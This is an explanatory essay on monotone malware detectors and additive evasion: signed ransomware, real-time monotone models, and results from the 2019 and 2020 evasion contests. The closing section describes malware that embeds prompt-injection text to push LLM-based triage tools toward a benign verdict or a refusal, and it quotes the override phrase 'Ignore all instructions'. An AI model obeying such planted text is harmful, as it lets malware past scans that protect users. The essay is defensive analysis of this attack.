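Microsoft's main example is LockerGoga, a family of ransomware that appeared in early 2019. The Center for Internet Security (2019) noted that a disproportionate number of LockerGoga's victims were industrial companies. One of them, the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, had to switch temporarily to manual production.

Some LockerGoga files carried a valid digital signature. To sign a program so that Windows trusts it, a developer needs a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that is supposed to check the developer's identity first. According to Microsoft, criminals often got certificates by impersonating legitimate registered businesses. An ordinary detector may treat a valid signature as evidence that a file is harmless. Microsoft's monotone models ignore signatures, so they could flag signed malware that would otherwise have gone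 undetected.

LockerGoga's signatures would almost certainly not have lowered its score on the monotone detector built by Incer and colleagues. They included signatures as a feature on the assumption that it is "presumably infeasible" for attackers to get one from a trusted signer. Their detector recognises only a hand-checked list of well-known companies, so a valid certificate is not enough. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, found that LockerGoga's signatures belonged to obscure firms such as ALISA LTD and KITTY'S LTD, which are very unlikely to have made the list.

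The LockerGoga case does show that a valid signature from an arbitrary company is weak evidence that a file is safe. The certificate authorities revoked the certificates too late for the first victims. Attackers have continued to abuse certificates. Antipov (2026) described 75 stolen signatures from DigiCert, a large certificate authority, in *75 украденных подписей DigiCert и троян 2008 года*. Even a short list of well-known signers is safe only as long as nobody steals their signing keys or tricks an authority into issuing a certificate in their name.

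Ignoring every signature avoids this risk, but it also discards evidence that could show a program is legitimate. Microsoft can accept this loss in its monotone models because it runs them alongside ordinary models that can still use signatures.

### Scoring a program while it runs

Defender's monotone models score a description of a file. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, most of them at the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, applied the same constraint to dynamic analysis. The models' input is a log of each system event and its arguments, such as the name of a file the program opened. The team tested the models on Kaspersky's sandbox data.

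A detector that protects a computer in real time can't wait for the complete log, because the damage may be done by then. It has to score the program again after each new event. An ordinary detector's score may rise above the threshold and then fall again, so it isn't clear when to stop the program. If Lₜ is the log up to event *t*, a monotone detector satisfies

f(L₁) ≤ f(L₂) ≤ f(L₃) ≤ …

Once the score rises above the threshold, it stays there. The constraint also prevents additive attacks, since making the program do extra harmless things only adds lines to the log. Chistyakov and colleagues give the example of a detector that treats starting a process from a standard directory as a sign of benign software. Malware could fool it by starting a few such processes in addition to its usual work.

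To get this guarantee, they had to make every step monotone, from the log to the score:

1. The detector turns the log into a graph that links each type of event to the arguments that occur with it. New events can only add to the graph.
2. It extracts patterns, each consisting of some event types and all the arguments they share. A new event can enlarge a pattern or create one, but can't remove any.
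3. It converts each pattern into 300 numbers, using the absolute values of the learned weights so that none is negative.
4. For each of the 300 numbers, it keeps the largest value that any pattern produced.
5. It combines these with counts of common events and passes them to a monotone classifier.

The earlier, unrestricted version also used averages and minimums in the fourth step. Both can fall when the program does something new. If one pattern has a value of 6 and harmless activity adds another with a value of 0, the average drops to 3 and the minimum to 0, but the maximum remains 6.

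Chistyakov and colleagues trained their models on 2.9 million logs and tested them on 1.2 million more. They measured the AUC, and for the real-time test they used the highest score each program reached.

| Detector | AUC, complete logs | AUC, real time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 99.9998% | 51.1% |
| Monotone, linear | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Monotone, deep network | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Monotone, min-max network | 99.4% | 99.4% |

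On complete logs, the monotonicity constraint worsens ranking more than it appears to. The ordinary network ranks a benign program as more suspicious than a malicious one in about 2 of every million pairs, while the best monotone network does so in about 6,200. Chistyakov and colleagues don't give a false positive rate, so it's unclear how many false alarms a user would see.

In real time, the ordinary network does hardly better than guessing. Chistyakov and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on benign features. A harmless program may look suspicious at first, and by the time its log contains enough harmless activity to offset this, the network has already raised a false alarm. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ordinary network was trained only on complete logs. But training it on partial logs would be difficult, since nobody knows how to label the beginning of a malicious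 program's log, when the program may not yet have done anything harmful.

In one example, the monotone detector monitored ransomware as it encrypted files one after another. The detector's score kept rising and crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the ransomware at that point would have saved the files it had not yet encrypted.

Monitoring on the user's own computer also helps against malware that does nothing harmful in a sandbox, because the malware must eventually act on that computer to do damage. The drawback is that a benign program can never lower its score. A backup tool looks more like ransomware with every file it rewrites, and a program that runs for weeks has more time to reach the threshold than one that runs for minutes in a sandbox.

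### The 2019 evasion contest

Companies rarely let outsiders examine their detectors, but contests do. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes the rules of a 2019 contest that the security company Endgame organised with two partners. Entrants received 50 malicious Windows files and had to modify them to evade up to three detectors while preserving the files' original function. The detectors and their parameters were public, so the entrants were white-box attackers.

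The detectors were MalConv, a version of MalConv without negative weights, and a set of decision trees that used EMBER's features. Contestants earned one point each time a file evaded a detector, for a maximum of 150. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, written by one of the organisers, about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one detector. Two reached the maximum score. The winner was William Fleshman, lead author of the paper that introduced the non-negative version of MalConv the year before.

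A score of 150 means that all 50 files evaded the non-negative detector. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, which covers only additions. The rules let entrants make any change that kept the malware working, including changes that hid content from static analysis. To find a real violation, the organisers would have needed a pair of descriptions with

x ≤ x′, f(x) ≥ t and f(x′) < t,

where *x* describes the original file, *x′* the altered one, and *t* is the threshold. Such a pair would reveal an error in the detector. If the altered file has lost a feature, however, x ≤ x′ is false and the guarantee never applied. The organisers' accounts don't break the results down by detector or report such a comparison.

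Finding errors of this kind is still one of the most useful things a contest can do. Fleshman and colleagues had already found by experiment that MalConv's padding could break the guarantee for small files. Dozens of contestants competing for a prize may try things that a detector's designers would not. But if they all fail, that shows only that they found no evasion in the time they had, whereas the proof covers every possible set of additions.

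The 2019 results are also a poor guide to detectors that a company could sell. The organisers set each detector's threshold low enough to flag all 50 original files, so both versions of MalConv had false positive rates above 50%, while the decision trees stayed below 0.5%. Elastic states that none of the three detectors was ready for production.

The low thresholds made evasion harder in one respect, because an entrant had to make a malicious file look less suspicious than most benign ones, which is more than a real attacker would need to do. But at least one of the original files presumably scored only just above the threshold, so a small drop in its score would have been enough to evade detection.

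Contests also differ from real attacks in that entrants started from finished programs, whereas real attackers more often change the source code or how they compile it, as Elastic points out. The results are therefore weak evidence of how hard it is for a malware author to remove a feature.

### The 2020 contest

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the next year's contest, which set a stricter standard for detectors. A detector had to flag at least 90% of malware, keep false positives to 1% or less, and decide within five seconds. The organisers checked this on files the defenders had never seen. Attackers then tried to get 50 malicious files past the accepted detectors. This time they could inspect only the organisers' baseline, which used EMBER's features. With the other detectors, they could only submit files and see the verdicts.

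CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that about 60 people registered, but only two teams submitted a valid detector. Five entrants evaded at least one of the three detectors. Quiring and colleagues won the defenders' part with a system called PEberus.

PEberus combines several kinds of detector and flags a file if any of them does. One is a set of monotone decision trees that use counts of short byte patterns. Quiring and colleagues chose absolute counts because proportions have a weakness, which Gimenez and colleagues later demonstrated with EMBER's features. They expected the monotone trees to detect less malware than ordinary trees, so they used them only as an additional defence.

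The organisers ranked the detectors by the share of working altered files that evaded each one.

| Detector | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| PEberus | 23% |
| Second team's detector | 58% |
| EMBER baseline | 94% |

One team got all 50 files past PEberus, so the 23% rate doesn't mean that the other 77% of the malware was impossible to disguise. The rate is much lower than that team's because it counts every entrant's working files, including many that had evaded only one of the other detectors. At a rate of 23%, the team's 50 successes alone imply a total of more than 200 working files.

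Quiring and colleagues explain that the winning attack obfuscated the malicious content, which their system couldn't detect because it relied entirely on static analysis. They had left out dynamic analysis because of the five-second limit, but recommend adding it in future. A product that can keep monitoring a program after it starts doesn't face that limit.

Another attack, which only added content from benign files, failed against PEberus every time. The monotone trees in PEberus would be expected to resist such an attack, but the system also checked for suspicious unused content, and its other detectors left out some of the features that are easiest to manipulate. Quiring and colleagues report results for the whole system, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

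The contest also showed how important it is to check that altered malware still works. In the last five days, a software error made the organisers' system accept every submitted file as working, even if it crashed. The organisers noticed only after they had chosen a winner of the attackers' part, and correcting the error changed the ranking. The new winners had also built the detector that came second, which gave them inside knowledge of one of their targets.

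CUJO AI's organiser then ran a small test on commercial products. On average, 79% of the products on VirusTotal flagged the first ten original files from the contest. After the organiser added meaningless content to the files, the average fell to 65%. The test suggests that additions affected some commercial products too. It doesn't show that the additions misled a learned detector, because some products also recognise known malware by an exact fingerprint of the file, which any change defeats.

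### Text meant to sway language models

Malware authors have recently begun using additive attacks against language models. Some security tools now extract text from a suspicious file and give it to a language model, which explains what the code does or judges whether it is malicious. Anything in that text can move the model's assessment toward malicious or benign, so malware authors add text written to influence it. Adding this text doesn't risk breaking the malicious function, because the text has no effect when the program runs.

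Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example of prompt injection in malware, from June 2025. It seemed to be an experiment, and the text failed to influence some of the models the researchers tried. By 2026 the technique had appeared in more serious malware. Mascellino's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage* (2026) describes a program linked to North Korea that gives attackers access to Apple computers. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine in 2026.

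The most systematic evidence comes from Cisco's security research group, Talos. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malicious files from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is far below the success rates of the best additive attacks on ordinary detectors in the laboratory, but adding the text takes almost no effort. At least four groups or individuals had copied the same passage word for word into their own scripts.

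These attacks don't always work by outweighing the evidence of malice. Some of the text tells the model that the file is harmless, but the script that ESET describes aimed to make the model refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. The tool would then have no verdict from the model, and the outcome would depend on how the tool handled a refusal.

Allowing the language model only to raise a file's score would help, but it wouldn't fully restore the guarantee. Suppose other detectors give a malicious file a score of 1.5, the model adds 1 when it recognises the malicious code, and the threshold is 2. The file scores 2.5, so the tool flags it. If added text makes the model refuse and the tool counts a refusal as 0, the score falls to 1.5 and the file passes. A file that reaches 2 from the other detectors alone stays flagged, whatever the model outputs.

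Fetterman recommends designing these tools so that the model treats text inside a file as evidence, never as an instruction. This is difficult because, as ESET notes, current language models can't reliably separate the two. But an instruction planted in a file has to be readable for the model to understand it, so a conventional scanner can find it too. A defender can then count it as a sign of malice, so that adding it raises the file's score.
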